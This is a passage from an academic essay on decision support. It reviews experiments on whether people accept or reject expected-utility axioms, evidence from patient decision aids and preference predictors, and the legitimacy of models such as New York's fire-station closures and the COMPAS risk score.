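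People sometimes give up the rule and sometimes the choice, much as Goodman described for reflective equilibrium, so they don't simply defer to their general principles. The many conflicts they left alone are harder to interpret. Some people may have wanted to keep the rule in general but make an exception in this case, while others may just have been tired. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts to resolve, participants left 33% of them alone at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

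Nielsen and Rehbeck ask whether a retirement adviser could improve someone's pension account by enforcing the assumptions of expected utility. Their results give little support for enforcing the independence axiom. When participants had selected that axiom but made choices that conflicted with it, they kept their original choices in 63% of the conflicts, either dropping the axiom or leaving the conflict unresolved. An adviser who treated a client's approval of the axiom as permission to correct the client's choices would often be acting against the client's wishes.

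An online follow-up with 500 people further weakens the case for independence. Participants selected independence more often than its opposite (75% against 25%). But when they had broken the rule they selected, they changed their choices to fit it in 31% of cases, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. If people adjust to an absurd rule as readily as to a sensible one, the adjustment is weak evidence for either rule.

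The follow-up also included puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Participants who did worse than average on these were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it (36% against 17%). Those who did better than average were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%). This is only a correlation, but it doesn't suggest that people accept independence simply by being more reflective.

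### Which violations do people correct?

Bayle and colleagues re-analysed the original laboratory data one axiom at a time. They objected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had tested some axioms with four choice problems and another with only one, so the overall result depended heavily on a few axioms. They also objected that participants with many violations counted more than those with few. After correcting for this as far as they could, they found that independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity were the only axioms that people were clearly more willing to change their choices to follow than to violate.

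They then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans, 78% of whom selected the axiom and 51% its opposite. Participants who had selected the axiom and then broken it corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This confirms that people see some violations of this axiom as mistakes. But participants left most violations uncorrected, and about half the sample had selected the opposite rule, which gives them B from a shorter list after they picked A from a longer one, so they probably hadn't thought much about either rule.

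Bayle and colleagues found no sign that people regard violations of the other four axioms as mistakes, but the evidence is thin in places. In the laboratory, participants violated the opposite of consistency only seven times, so a comparison with consistency itself could hardly have revealed a difference. People did change their choices to fit consistency in 79% of conflicts, which looks very much like correcting a mistake. Bayle and colleagues accept that this axiom needs a larger sample.

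Bayle and colleagues suggest that independence, branch independence and stochastic dominance are complex because they involve mixtures of lotteries, so people may fail to see that they have broken one of these rules even when someone shows them. Yet they also write that violations of independence are better understood as a rejection of the axiom. An analyst should therefore explain the conflict better to a client who can't see it, perhaps by drawing the two stages of the Allais choice, but stop correcting a client who sees it and isn't troubled.

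Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried to remove the complexity by splitting independence into six simpler axioms. They tested these, along with transitivity, on 596 students at Cornell University. The students made hypothetical investment choices that determined how much they could spend each year in retirement. One of the six axioms requires the same choice whether the chances are shown in stages or already multiplied together. If a student answered two such versions differently, the researchers showed both answers on one screen and asked whether it made sense for them to be the same or different. The student could then change one answer, both or neither.

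Of the 596 students, 237 came back for a second session two to four weeks later. In this group, inconsistent answers fell from 22.4% of the possible cases at the start to 8.4% at the end of the second session, and violations of transitivity fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Benjamin and colleagues also invited students to reconsider answers that were already consistent. Students changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46% of the inconsistent ones, so they weren't changing answers just because they had been asked to reconsider them. However, students who are asked whether two answers should match may take the question as a hint that they should.

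People resisted one of the six simple axioms, which requires them to ignore outcomes that might have happened but didn't, and inconsistencies of this kind did not decline in either session. We would expect someone with Allais's preferences to reject this part of independence, because he cares about the certain 3,000 he could have had. Both explanations for the violations may therefore be partly right. People seem to accept most of independence once they understand it, but many continue to care about what might have been.

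Practice without explanation seems to achieve less. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), people chose repeatedly from sets of lotteries, and the share who violated independence fell only from 32% to 25%.

### Who gets to refuse

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise only if they had first selected an axiom and then broken it. The revisions therefore leave out anyone who disliked the axiom, broke it and would gladly have done so again. A different objection, from Benjamin and colleagues, is that a plausible rule is itself an argument for following it, while participants saw no argument for breaking it.

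Herweg and colleagues changed the design to make the axioms easier to reject. They dropped the absurd opposites, since these may have made the real axioms look good by comparison, and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. Everyone could revise their choices, and saw all their choices about one axiom together. The experiment covered stochastic dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. In this study, consistency required people to treat two lotteries alike if they gave the same chances of the same prizes, even when the prizes were assigned to different numbers.

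They also used lotteries that give people a reason to break the axioms. In this example, the computer draws a number that determines which column pays out:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30. Lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and lottery 2 a 38% chance, so stochastic dominance requires choosing lottery 1. But if the last column comes up, someone who chose lottery 1 gets nothing and knows he would have won €30 with lottery 2. Choosing lottery 2 can also cause regret, in the second column, where he gets €9 instead of €30, but he may reasonably find that easier to bear.

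In the main experiment, 237 people in Bonn made such choices for all four axioms, giving 948 person-axiom pairs. On average, people selected an axiom 61% of the time, ranging from 83% for stochastic dominance to 40% for branch independence. In 59% of the 948 cases they never broke the axiom, and in 16% their behaviour was hard to interpret. In the remaining quarter, Herweg and colleagues classified about 70% of the violations as intentional (about 18% of all cases) and 30% as mistakes. Herweg and colleagues (2024) reported the same experiment earlier in a CESifo working paper with the same title, so the two versions count as one piece of evidence.

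The definitions somewhat favour the conclusion that people reject the axiom. People counted as having made a mistake only if they changed their choices and ended up in favour of the axiom. Those who had not selected the axiom at the start could count as intentional violators by changing nothing, whether from conviction or because they wanted to finish. Herweg and colleagues considered this problem and found that 29% of the intentional violations involved a change of mind about the axiom, compared with 3% of the mistakes. So some of those who rejected the axiom had clearly reconsidered it, but the others might not have.

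The result also depends heavily on whom one counts. When Herweg and colleagues looked only at people who had selected the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom:

| Axiom | Intentional, everyone | Intentional, only those who first selected the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45% | 13% |
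| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck's count is good for finding out whether people who like a rule will keep to it when it conflicts with their choices. An analyst usually doesn't know whether her client likes the rule, so the count that includes everyone is more useful to her. Neither count justifies applying the axioms to a client without asking first.

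### Layouts and arguments

Whether people violate an axiom can depend on how the lotteries are displayed. In Bonn, 52% of participants violated stochastic dominance at least once when they could see which prizes fell on the same numbers. Another 112 people saw only a list of each lottery's prizes and chances, and none violated it. For the other three axioms, the share of intentional violations hardly changed. In an experiment in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, Allais's pattern disappeared when the display split the outcomes into smaller parts.

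An analyst can therefore create or remove a violation by changing the layout, without presenting any argument. The plain list isn't neutral either, because it leaves out information that a client who cares about regret needs. The analyst would learn more by showing the client both layouts and asking whether the difference matters to him.

The studies also differ in too many other ways to say exactly why their results disagree. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked about general rules, and people may approve of a rule more readily when they can't see a case in which following it has a drawback. Humphrey and Kruse used particular lotteries, but they also gave people written arguments, including one for breaking the axiom. Herweg and colleagues removed the opposite rules, renamed the axioms, chose different lotteries and opened the revisions to everyone. They separately checked only the effects of the layout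 and of counting everyone. Measuring the effect of the opposite rules, for example, would require running the same experiment with and without them.

### The experiment nobody has run

No study appears to have given people arguments, counter-arguments and replies until their answers stopped changing. Benjamin and colleagues came closest to testing stability by having students reconsider their answers several times over two sessions. But the students saw their own inconsistent answers, not a debate about the axioms, and the researchers don't know whether more rounds would have changed more answers. In a 2022 doctoral thesis, Kruse showed some participants the arguments for both Savage and Allais. These participants switched about as readily as those who had read only one argument, but they saw no replies.

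With the Allais choices, such an experiment could start with the argument based on a draw that sends three people in four home. The next argument would be that only the first choice offers something certain to lose. A defender of independence could reply that the regret of losing it passes quickly and that avoiding it isn't worth accepting a worse chance. A critic could answer that people have to live with their regrets whether or not those regrets are rational under a theory. Different participants would hear the arguments in different orders and return weeks later to hear new ones. Some would probably end up accepting the axiom and some rejecting it, while others might keep changing sides. Existing studies can't distinguish this last group from people who have made up their minds.

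An analyst doesn't need to wait for the experiment, because she only has to find out what her own client thinks. She can apply Cailloux and Meinard's check for operational validity, which tests whether the client accepts a reply to each of his objections, to an axiom as well as to a treatment. If the patient still wants the certain eight years in the first choice and the 20% chance of eleven in the second, she can ask whether regret is his reason. If so, she can include regret in the description of the outcomes and see whether expected utility now fits his choices. If he doesn't accept independence itself, she needs a different method.

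## What decision aids for patients show

Economists have tested the axioms on a few thousand people, but medical researchers have studied helping people with real decisions on a much larger scale. A patient decision aid is a pamphlet, video or website for people choosing between medical options. Its designers want patients to choose by their own values, which is close to what Cailloux and Meinard ask of an analyst.

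### What an aid contains

Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) write in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* that an aid, at a minimum, makes the decision explicit, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps the patient work out how much these matter to him.

Suppose the pianist's hospital gives him an aid before his appointment. It begins with the fact that there are two reasonable treatments, because he may assume his doctor has already chosen one. A table then compares them on survival, time in hospital and side effects.

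The table gives the risk of numb fingers as a number, such as 40 patients in 100 (an invented figure), rather than just calling it "common". In *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013) report that patients form more realistic expectations when aids give probabilities as numbers. A careful designer would add that 60 in 100 keep the feeling in their fingers, because people tend to avoid risks when outcomes are described as gains and take them when outcomes are described as losses.

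The last part is an exercise for clarifying values. Some aids only describe the options vividly and leave the patient to think. Others give him a task, and Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, catalogue more than a dozen kinds. These are some of them, with answers the pianist might give:

| Exercise | What the patient does | The pianist's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pros and cons | Lists advantages and drawbacks, or marks the ones that matter to him | Marks "six more months" and "numb fingers" |
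| Rating | Scores the importance of each feature separately | 8 for survival, 9 for his fingers |
| Ranking | Puts the features in order | Fingers first, survival second |
| Paired comparison | Says how strongly he prefers one package of features to another | Strongly prefers 18 months of playing to 24 without it |
| Time trade-off | Says how much of his remaining life he would give up to spend the rest in full health | Would give up 12 of the 24 months on treatment A |
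| Decision analysis | Rates the features, and a model calculates which option fits best | Learns that his ratings favour treatment B |

A time trade-off is one way to get the weight of 0.5 that the pianist gave to life on treatment A. Rating each feature is quicker, but he could give them all a 10 without considering how they conflict.

### Why the option chosen is not the test

Researchers can test a cancer drug by counting the survivors. If they judged the pianist's aid by survival, it would count as a failure whenever it helped someone choose a shorter life that he preferred. Sepucha and colleagues object that such a measure requires a "global standard", for example that a longer life is always better, although patients differ in how much time they would give up for a better quality of life. This would be an outside standard, like a ranking of treatments by survival.

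Health outcomes are also a poor way to judge decisions made under uncertainty. A patient who has good reasons for choosing surgery and then suffers a rare complication may still have made a good choice. Sepucha and colleagues compare such a choice to a bet, which people should judge by the odds.

They therefore propose two tests of the decision itself. The first is whether the patient knows the relevant facts, which researchers check with factual questions rather than by asking whether he feels informed. The second is whether his choice fits his values, which is the value-congruence that Debrabander and Mertes wanted to measure for Watson.

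If a well-informed man declines bowel cancer screening because the test bothers him more than the risk, the aid has succeeded by this standard, even if screening would have improved his chance of a long life. Public health officials may dislike that result, and a clinic that earns bonuses for high screening rates has a reason not to offer the aid.

### How far doctors misjudge what patients want

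Doctors may need decision aids partly because they often don't know what their patients value. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012) collected evidence of this in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*. Doctors believed 71% of patients with breast cancer rated keeping their breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients did. They believed 96% of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but 59% did. In a study of dementia, patients valued staying alive with severe mental decline much less than doctors expected.

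These figures compare doctors' beliefs about a group with the group's answers, so they don't measure how often doctors misjudged individual patients. A woman may also care a great deal about keeping her breast without making it a top priority. Still, a doctor who believes that seven in ten patients have this priority will probably steer some of them wrongly.

A mistake about what a patient wants may go unnoticed. Mulley and colleagues imagine a 78-year-old woman, Susan, with heart failure who agrees to breast cancer surgery on her doctor's advice. Afterwards she talks to a friend who chose hormone therapy instead because she expected to die of something else before the cancer caused any trouble. Susan then bitterly regrets her operation. The hospital would have launched an inquiry if the pathologist had found no cancer, but nobody investigates because Susan did have cancer.

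Mulley and colleagues call the doctor's error a "preference misdiagnosis". The comparison with illness is useful because it makes the patient's values something the doctor has to find out. It may also mislead, since a tumour exists before anyone looks for it, while Susan may have had no settled preference before she talked to her friend. Mulley and colleagues want doctors to infer what the patient would choose if fully informed, which is much the same as a deliberated judgment.

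The local supply of treatment seems to fill the gap when doctors are unsure what patients want. In 2010, the rate at which English health authorities provided a procedure to widen narrowed heart arteries varied almost tenfold, from just over 10 to just under 100 per 100,000 people. Patients' values are unlikely to vary that much from one district to the next. (Mulley and Elwyn both had professional interests in decision aids, which they disclosed, but the figures come from other studies.)

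### What 209 trials found

Stacey and colleagues' 2024 review is the latest on decision aids for patients from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials. It covers 209 randomised trials, with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. The trials compared the aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

| Outcome | Effect of an aid | Trials | Certainty |
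|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 94% more patients | 25 | High |
| Feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 10.0 points lower | 58 | High |
| Being unclear about one's values, out of 100 | 7.9 points lower | 55 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% fewer patients | 21 | High |
| Informed choice that fits the patient's values | 75% more patients | 21 | Moderate |
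| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 | High |

Decision aids reliably increase patients' knowledge, which is not surprising when some of the control groups received no information. They also led about 19 more patients in every 100 to make an informed choice that fit their values, a result that matters more for non-paternalism. But only a tenth of the trials measured this, so Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* expresses only moderate confidence in the result.

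Consultations took only about a minute and a half longer when doctor and patient used the aid together, and did not take longer when the patient had used it beforehand.

Stacey and colleagues treat the option chosen as a secondary outcome. In the 2014 version of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, patients with an aid were 21% less likely to choose major elective surgery over more conservative options, and 13% less likely to choose a blood test for prostate cancer. For most other decisions, the effect varied. A fall in surgery is good news only if the patients who turned it down were better informed and had a clearer sense of their values, because an aid that exaggerated the risks would also reduce surgery.

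A British trial with 894 women who had heavy menstrual bleeding helps separate the two influences. Mulley and colleagues report that the rate of surgery fell from 48% to 38% among women who received an aid and an interview about their preferences. Witteman and colleagues add that information alone did not change the women's choices. The interview must therefore have made the difference, either because it helped the women see what they wanted or because the interviewers influenced them. The interviewed women were also more satisfied, which fits the first explanation better but doesn't exclude the second.

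### Which values should the choice fit?

To establish that a choice fits a patient's values, researchers have to know those values. Several trials in an earlier Cochrane review used a composite measure that counted a choice as informed and values-based if the patient scored well on a knowledge test, felt clear about her values and could name the option she wanted. Sepucha and colleagues point out that some versions of this measure never compared the option with the patient's values. Results from those versions may only repeat the finding that aids improve knowledge and reduce uncertainty. Composite measures of this kind were still the most common in the 2024 review.

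Other researchers ask patients what matters to them and then check whether their choice matches their answers. This works only if the answers are reasonably stable. *Clarifying values* (Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which men with early prostate cancer listed the treatment features that were affecting their decision, used a decision aid, and answered again a few hours later. Almost all changed their lists, although they had already discussed their treatment with two specialists.

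Even stable answers may not be very informative. Howard, Bansback and colleagues (2017), in *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, surveyed 810 Canadian patients aged 50 and over about care at the end of life. On a scale from 1 to 10, the median rating was 10 for being comfortable, having more time with family and not having death prolonged, and 8 for living as long as possible. These goals often conflict in a hospital, but patients who rated comfort highly were, if anything, slightly more likely to rate a long life highly too.

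The ratings were also almost unrelated to the treatment the patients said they would want, with scores of 0.03 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Most of these patients were well and had no decision to make, so a seriously ill person might answer more carefully. In *Measuring decision quality*, breast cancer survivors who rated their goals twice gave moderately consistent answers, but two of the five goals had the same problem as the earlier ratings, because most people rated them near the top.

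If the pianist's priorities change while he uses the aid, a defender of deliberated judgment would count the later ones, because the pianist has heard more by then. But the exercise may have changed them simply by drawing attention to his hands. Fagerlin and colleagues mention evidence from outside medicine that people who reason about pros and cons concentrate on what is easy to put into words, and may neglect what would satisfy them in the long run. The pianist might concentrate on "six more months" because it is easier to write in a list than what music means to him.

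A researcher who questions the pianist only once, straight after the exercise, can't tell these possibilities apart. She would have to ask him again some days later, preferably after he had heard the best case for the other treatment.

### Showing patients which option fits

Designers must also decide whether the aid should show the patient which option his answers favour. In *What Helps People Make Values-Congruent Medical Decisions?*, Witteman, Julien and colleagues (2020) tested 11 strategies in six online experiments. Almost 6,700 Americans imagined having colon cancer and chose between two operations.

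Rating scales and lists of pros and cons made participants feel less conflicted, but did not bring their choices closer to their stated values. Strategies that used a mathematical model to show which operation fitted participants' answers reduced conflict and also brought choices closer to stated values. Feeling at ease with a decision is therefore weak evidence that it fits one's values, and a designer who asked only about patients' feelings would have kept exercises that didn't improve that fit. Fagerlin and colleagues found that pros and cons were the most common exercise, and only 39% of exercises showed patients their results.

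The 2021 review by Witteman and colleagues gives weaker support for the same conclusion. In 11 trials, exercises of all kinds reduced the share of choices that conflicted with the patient's values by four percentage points, and decision analysis did better than the rest. But the reviewers found no significant difference between trials of exercises that showed people the implications of their values and trials of exercises that didn't. Many of the decisions were hypothetical.

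A simpler explanation for the success of decision analysis may be that the program's advice and the researcher's measure of success are based on the same ratings. Suppose a program calculates that B best fits the pianist's ratings and recommends it. He chooses B, and the researcher compares B with the same ratings and records a good fit. The result would have been the same if he had filled in the ratings carelessly and then followed the program's suggestion. Witteman and colleagues warn that the advantage "may reflect similarities between the process and the outcome". They also note that a program with a fixed list of features may have no place for one that the patient cares about, such as his daughter's wedding.

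Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, used an exercise that doesn't name the best option. The 282 Dutch participants, who had all had some form of cancer, imagined choosing between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy for early lung cancer. One group made 12 paired comparisons between unnamed treatments, then learned which features seemed most important to them, based on their answers. A second group ranked the features, and a third had no exercise.

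The paired comparisons more than doubled the odds that a participant's preference fitted their values, compared with no exercise, but participants felt no clearer about those values. The comparisons also moved preferences towards surgery. On a scale from 0 (surgery) to 10 (radiotherapy), the average was 6.3 without an exercise and 5.0 after the comparisons.

This seems to show that an exercise can improve fit without naming an option, but the groups are hard to compare. Yılmaz and colleagues inferred values from the paired comparisons in one group and from a ranking in the others. The group without an exercise ranked the features only after stating a preference. The researchers added the measure of fit after collecting the data. They left out feedback on the treatments and note that such feedback may steer decisions too much.

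Whether it does depends largely on how the aid presents the result. If the result reads "Your answers favour treatment B because you rated your fingers above survival", the pianist can reject it by changing a rating or objecting that the aid left out the wedding, but a green label on treatment B gives him no reasoning to dispute. Trials could measure this difference by checking how many patients overrule the model and whether they can say why. Regret is another test that doesn't depend on the model's arithmetic. In one trial in the 2021 review, an exercise reduced regret, but only after a year.

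### Patients who want the doctor to decide

The Cochrane reviewers count it as an improvement that fewer patients leave the decision to the clinician. It is an improvement for patients who never realised they had a choice, but a patient can also choose, after careful thought, to let the clinician decide. A common questionnaire offers five answers, from "I prefer to make the final decision" to "I prefer my doctor to make the decision", and researchers have no reason to count the last as a failure.

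A patient who asks a frightening question and receives a neutral leaflet may also feel abandoned. Sepucha and colleagues list this as a possible harm of decision aids, along with anxiety at learning how uncertain the doctors are, and note that researchers have paid little attention to such harms. The 2024 review found no extra regret, which is reassuring, but someone can feel alone while deciding and have no regrets afterwards.

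Mulley and colleagues reply that sharing a decision doesn't mean leaving the patient to make it alone. In their view, a patient who asks for a recommendation should get one, and nobody should make him feel inferior for asking. The doctor first explains that the best choice depends on what matters to him, goes through the options while watching how he reacts, and checks that she has understood his priorities. She then recommends a treatment and asks whether the recommendation feels right. If she isn't yet sure what he cares about, she says so and asks more questions.

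This is a good answer for most patients, since it gives them advice without replacing their values with the doctor's. It is less helpful for patients who don't want to discuss priorities, and it requires time and skill. In the trials that Witteman and colleagues reviewed, open conversations about values did not produce strong results. In one trial of 99 people with advanced cancer, they improved communication about future care but also increased patients' distress.

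### Predicting the choice of a patient who cannot speak

None of this is possible with an unconscious patient. Doctors usually ask relatives what he would have wanted, but Howard and colleagues cite research showing that people who decide for a patient are often unsure of his preferences. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", a statistical model that would estimate his choice from the preferences of people with similar characteristics. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personal version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing and other records about him. Bioethicists have since disputed whether such a prediction could substitute for his own judgment.

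Supporters can point out that relatives are also guessing, and may be exhausted or confuse the patient's wishes with their own. If a model guessed right more often, ignoring it would give more patients treatment they would have refused. Mulley and colleagues already want doctors to start from data about what similar patients prefer, but they insist that such data can't settle the matter and that the doctor must talk to the patient whenever possible.

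Critics object that a correct guess is not the same as a judgment. A model might predict that the pianist would refuse treatment A because most men of his age and education do, but he wouldn't give that as a reason. The personal version comes closer to his reasons, but it learns from emails he wrote when he was healthy and hadn't heard any of the arguments. It may predict his shallow preferences well and still miss what he would think after learning about the numbness. The prostate patients who changed their lists within hours suggest that this gap can be large.

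The gap is also hard to measure. Researchers can compare a model's predictions with conscious patients' answers, but those answers may change with more information. The pianist also can't confirm that a reply defeats his objection, as Cailloux and Meinard require. Relatives can't confirm it for him either, so this is a reason to treat both their guess and the model's as evidence about him, not to prefer theirs. A doctor could show the pianist's wife the prediction and the writing it rests on, and ask whether the prediction sounds like him. She may know that he wrote those emails before he started playing again.

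## What makes an aided decision legitimate

The pianist's choice of treatment mainly affects him, so his own judgment is a natural test of the advice. But if a fire department asks an analyst which stations to close, the decision also affects the people who live near those stations, who didn't ask for the analyst's help.

Operational researchers distinguish a model's validity from its legitimacy. In *Model legitimisation in operational research* (1996), Landry, Banville and Oral argued that an organisation will accept a model only if it is both valid and legitimate. Validity concerns the analyst and the client, and Meinard and Tsoukiàs, in their 2022 chapter on legitimacy, require a valid model to make sense to both. The analyst checks that the model is technically correct, for example that its ranking of the options doesn't change when she converts prices from euros to dollars. The client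 checks that it answers his question and that he can use it. Legitimacy concerns everyone with a claim to be convinced, including people who took no part in the work.

### A spreadsheet and a fire department

*A real world MCDA application*, by Paschetta and Tsoukiàs, describes how a large Italian company set out in 1996 to buy mapping software for its whole network. The company wanted several hundred licences and had a budget of several million euros. The analysts had only six offers to evaluate, but their model judged each one on 183 points. They rated the offers as good or bad in absolute terms, because the best of the six might still be bad.

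When the study was complete, the company's general IT manager almost dismissed it as too complicated for his staff. He changed his mind when he learned that it ran on a spreadsheet, which his staff knew how to use. The analysts had chosen the spreadsheet only to build a prototype quickly, and Meinard and Tsoukiàs admit that chance saved the project. They present this as a valid model that nearly failed for lack of legitimacy. But they also list usability among the things that make a model valid for the client, so the case shows how much validity and legitimacy overlap.

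The New York case involves many more people. Between 1963 and 1968, fire alarms in the city rose from 116,000 to 227,000 while the number of firefighters hardly changed. The mayor brought in the RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its military work. Green and Kolesar (2004) describe the project in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*; Kolesar was on the RAND team. The researchers found that the average distance a fire engine travels is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of available fire companies, so closing a quarter of them lengthens the average trip by only about 15%. When the city ran short of money, it used RAND's models to find the closures that would do the least damage. By 1978 it had closed 24 company locations.

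The mayor had hired RAND without consulting the city's agencies, and some officials regarded the researchers as spies for City Hall. Stopwatches for timing the engines were thrown against firehouse walls. The firefighters' union defeated every plan to put more crews on duty in the evening, when most fires broke out. The union and the affected neighbourhoods also challenged the closures in court but lost, partly because the supporting analysis was strong.

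Meinard and Tsoukiàs describe this as a technically successful project that achieved much less than it could have because society did not accept it. Green and Kolesar's history only partly fits that description, since the staffing plans failed but the closures went ahead over the residents' objections. A city with enough power can carry out a decision that many of the people affected consider illegitimate.

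Critics also denied that the models were valid. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), Wallace and Wallace call RAND's work "pseudoscience" and blame the closures for an epidemic of fires in poor neighbourhoods. They had campaigned against the closures since the 1970s. Members of the RAND team complained in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* that the Wallaces had been repeating the same allegations for years. Landlords were abandoning buildings in the same neighbourhoods at the time, so it is hard to say how many of the fires the closures caused.

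UFOA's *Fire Department Performance Management*, from the fire officers' union, relays a criticism that doesn't depend on that number, which is that the models measured travel time instead of deaths, injuries and damage. An extra minute matters more in a crowded tenement than on a suburban street. Tenement residents could have told the analysts this at the start, so asking them might have made the models more valid as well as more legitimate.

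### Fair procedures and good outcomes

Landry and his colleagues described legitimisation as comparing an action with a "code" of values and norms. They did not explain clearly what the code contains, and theories of legitimacy differ on this point.

A decision is legitimate on a *procedural* theory if people made it in the right way, for instance by following the law or letting citizens take part. It is legitimate on a *substantive* theory if it brings about a good state of affairs, such as greater welfare for everyone affected. Meinard and Tsoukiàs show the difference with an example in which a majority votes to deny a minority access to education and health insurance. A procedural theorist might accept the result because the vote was fair, while a substantive theorist would reject it because it leaves the minority oppressed.

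To defend the New York closures, the city's lawyers could point out that the courts had heard the objections and rejected them, but a substantive theorist would want to know whether more people died in fires.

Some theories combine outcomes and procedures. On what philosophers call an *epistemic* theory, procedures are valuable only because they are the most reliable way to reach good outcomes. Rights are also hard to classify. The right to vote is a right to take part in a procedure, but who has it is a fact about a society.

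The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) similarly begins with the question of whether the concept is descriptive or normative. Meinard and Tsoukiàs think a survey of what the public considers legitimate can't settle this dispute, because many people have no opinion about legitimacy until a researcher asks, and may change the one they give when they learn more. The researcher also has to choose the wording, which can affect the answers. An analyst has the same difficulties with a client's first answer, but a survey repeats them across many respondents.

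### Convincing people honestly

Meinard and Tsoukiàs treat each theory of legitimacy as a source of possible justifications, rather than choosing between the theories. They borrow from deliberative democracy the idea that people with different values can still make collective decisions if they can justify them to one another. An official defending a station closure, for example, might tell one resident that the council followed the law and another that a second station is three streets away.

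On this account, help with a decision is legitimate if the analyst, or anyone else, produces a justification that meets two conditions. *Effectiveness* requires the justification to convince the people it is addressed to. *Truthfulness* requires the analyst to build it around an active search for "as many and as diverse counterarguments as possible". The justification is always provisional, because someone may later raise a new objection.

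Neither effectiveness nor truthfulness alone is enough to make an aided decision legitimate. If only effectiveness counted, an analyst could make a decision legitimate by deceiving people. For example, a fire department may convince residents with a map of average travel times that omits evenings, when the nearest engine is usually busy, but only because the residents don't know about the evenings. Truthfulness alone would let the department close the station after answering each of 400 objections in a technical appendix, even if nobody understood the answers.

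The search for objections is meant to prevent manipulation, because a misleading argument usually works by leaving out inconvenient facts. An analyst who looks for those facts, especially among outsiders and people such processes usually ignore, will find it hard to mislead anyone. This resembles the test for deliberated judgment, except that the objections come from everyone, not only the client.

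John Rawls held that a justification must be acceptable to all reasonable citizens, and left it to them to say what "reasonable" means. The philosopher David Estlund objected that many rival groups could each call themselves the reasonable ones. Meinard and Tsoukiàs think their truthfulness condition makes it unnecessary to decide who counts as reasonable, because a justification will "by definition" convince everybody if the search for objections is thorough and the analyst successfully answers every one.

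This is true but not very helpful, because it assumes that the answers convince everyone who objects. A firefighter who will lose his job may never accept the closure of his station, however good the argument. If legitimacy requires his agreement, he has a veto. Jürgen Habermas avoids this with a weaker condition: according to *Norms in Deliberation*, he counts a norm as valid if everyone it may affect *could* agree to it in a rational discussion. Somebody then has to judge what the firefighter would accept in such a discussion, and may get it wrong in a way that suits the city. It seems more workable to treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, and to report who remains unconvinced and why.

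### Deciding together whether to adopt a norm

The search for counter-arguments comes from Meinard and Cailloux's 2020 rules, which are meant to help an analyst and client decide whether to adopt a norm. As Meinard and Tsoukiàs describe it, the analyst looks for objections to the norm itself and improves the justification by defending it against all of them.

In New York, one such norm was that a plan is better if it shortens the average trip across the city. An analyst who followed this approach would first state the norm, since the fire chief may have taken it for granted. She would then ask people in the Bronx what is wrong with it. They might reply that the average can be good even when the response in one district is very slow. If the chief finds this convincing, he and the analyst can change the norm.

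Green and Kolesar describe a 1976 model by Kenneth Rider that makes this change possible. It included a number that fire managers could adjust to trade a short average travel time citywide against equal travel times across districts. The managers could see the norm and decide on it themselves. Residents had no say in the choice, so under Meinard and Cailloux's approach the analyst would also have to collect residents' objections to it.

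Because no search can ever be complete, Meinard and Cailloux aim only for the best justification of a norm available in the circumstances. This is reasonable, but it leaves the analyst to judge whether she has searched enough. She could search for five minutes and declare the norm justified, and a client who is paying by the day will often want her to stop early. She could at least publish a list of the people she asked, so that anyone she missed can come forward.

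### A risk score for judges

Meinard and Tsoukiàs apply their theory to COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Critics said it was racially discriminatory, and the debate that followed was largely about whether its scores were fair.

Fairness has several precise definitions, and a program often can't satisfy them all. Suppose it sorts 100 defendants from each of two groups into high and low risk.

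| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, commit another crime | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, commit another crime | 10 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| Commit no further crime | 60 | 72 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 20 (**33%**) | 8 (**11%**) |

In both groups, people labeled high-risk have a 60% chance of committing another crime, so the program is fair by one definition. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group 1 are three times as likely to get that label, so the program is unfair by another definition. Because more people in group 1 reoffend, changing an imperfect program to remove this difference will generally make the label indicate a different chance of reoffending in each group. The program can produce these results without knowing anyone's race.

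Meinard and Tsoukiàs therefore consider COMPAS illegitimate because someone chose one conception of fairness and imposed it without discussion or explanation, rather than because the tool is unfair. The judge sees the score but not the choice behind it. Rosalind McDougall found the same fault in Watson's ranking of cancer treatments.

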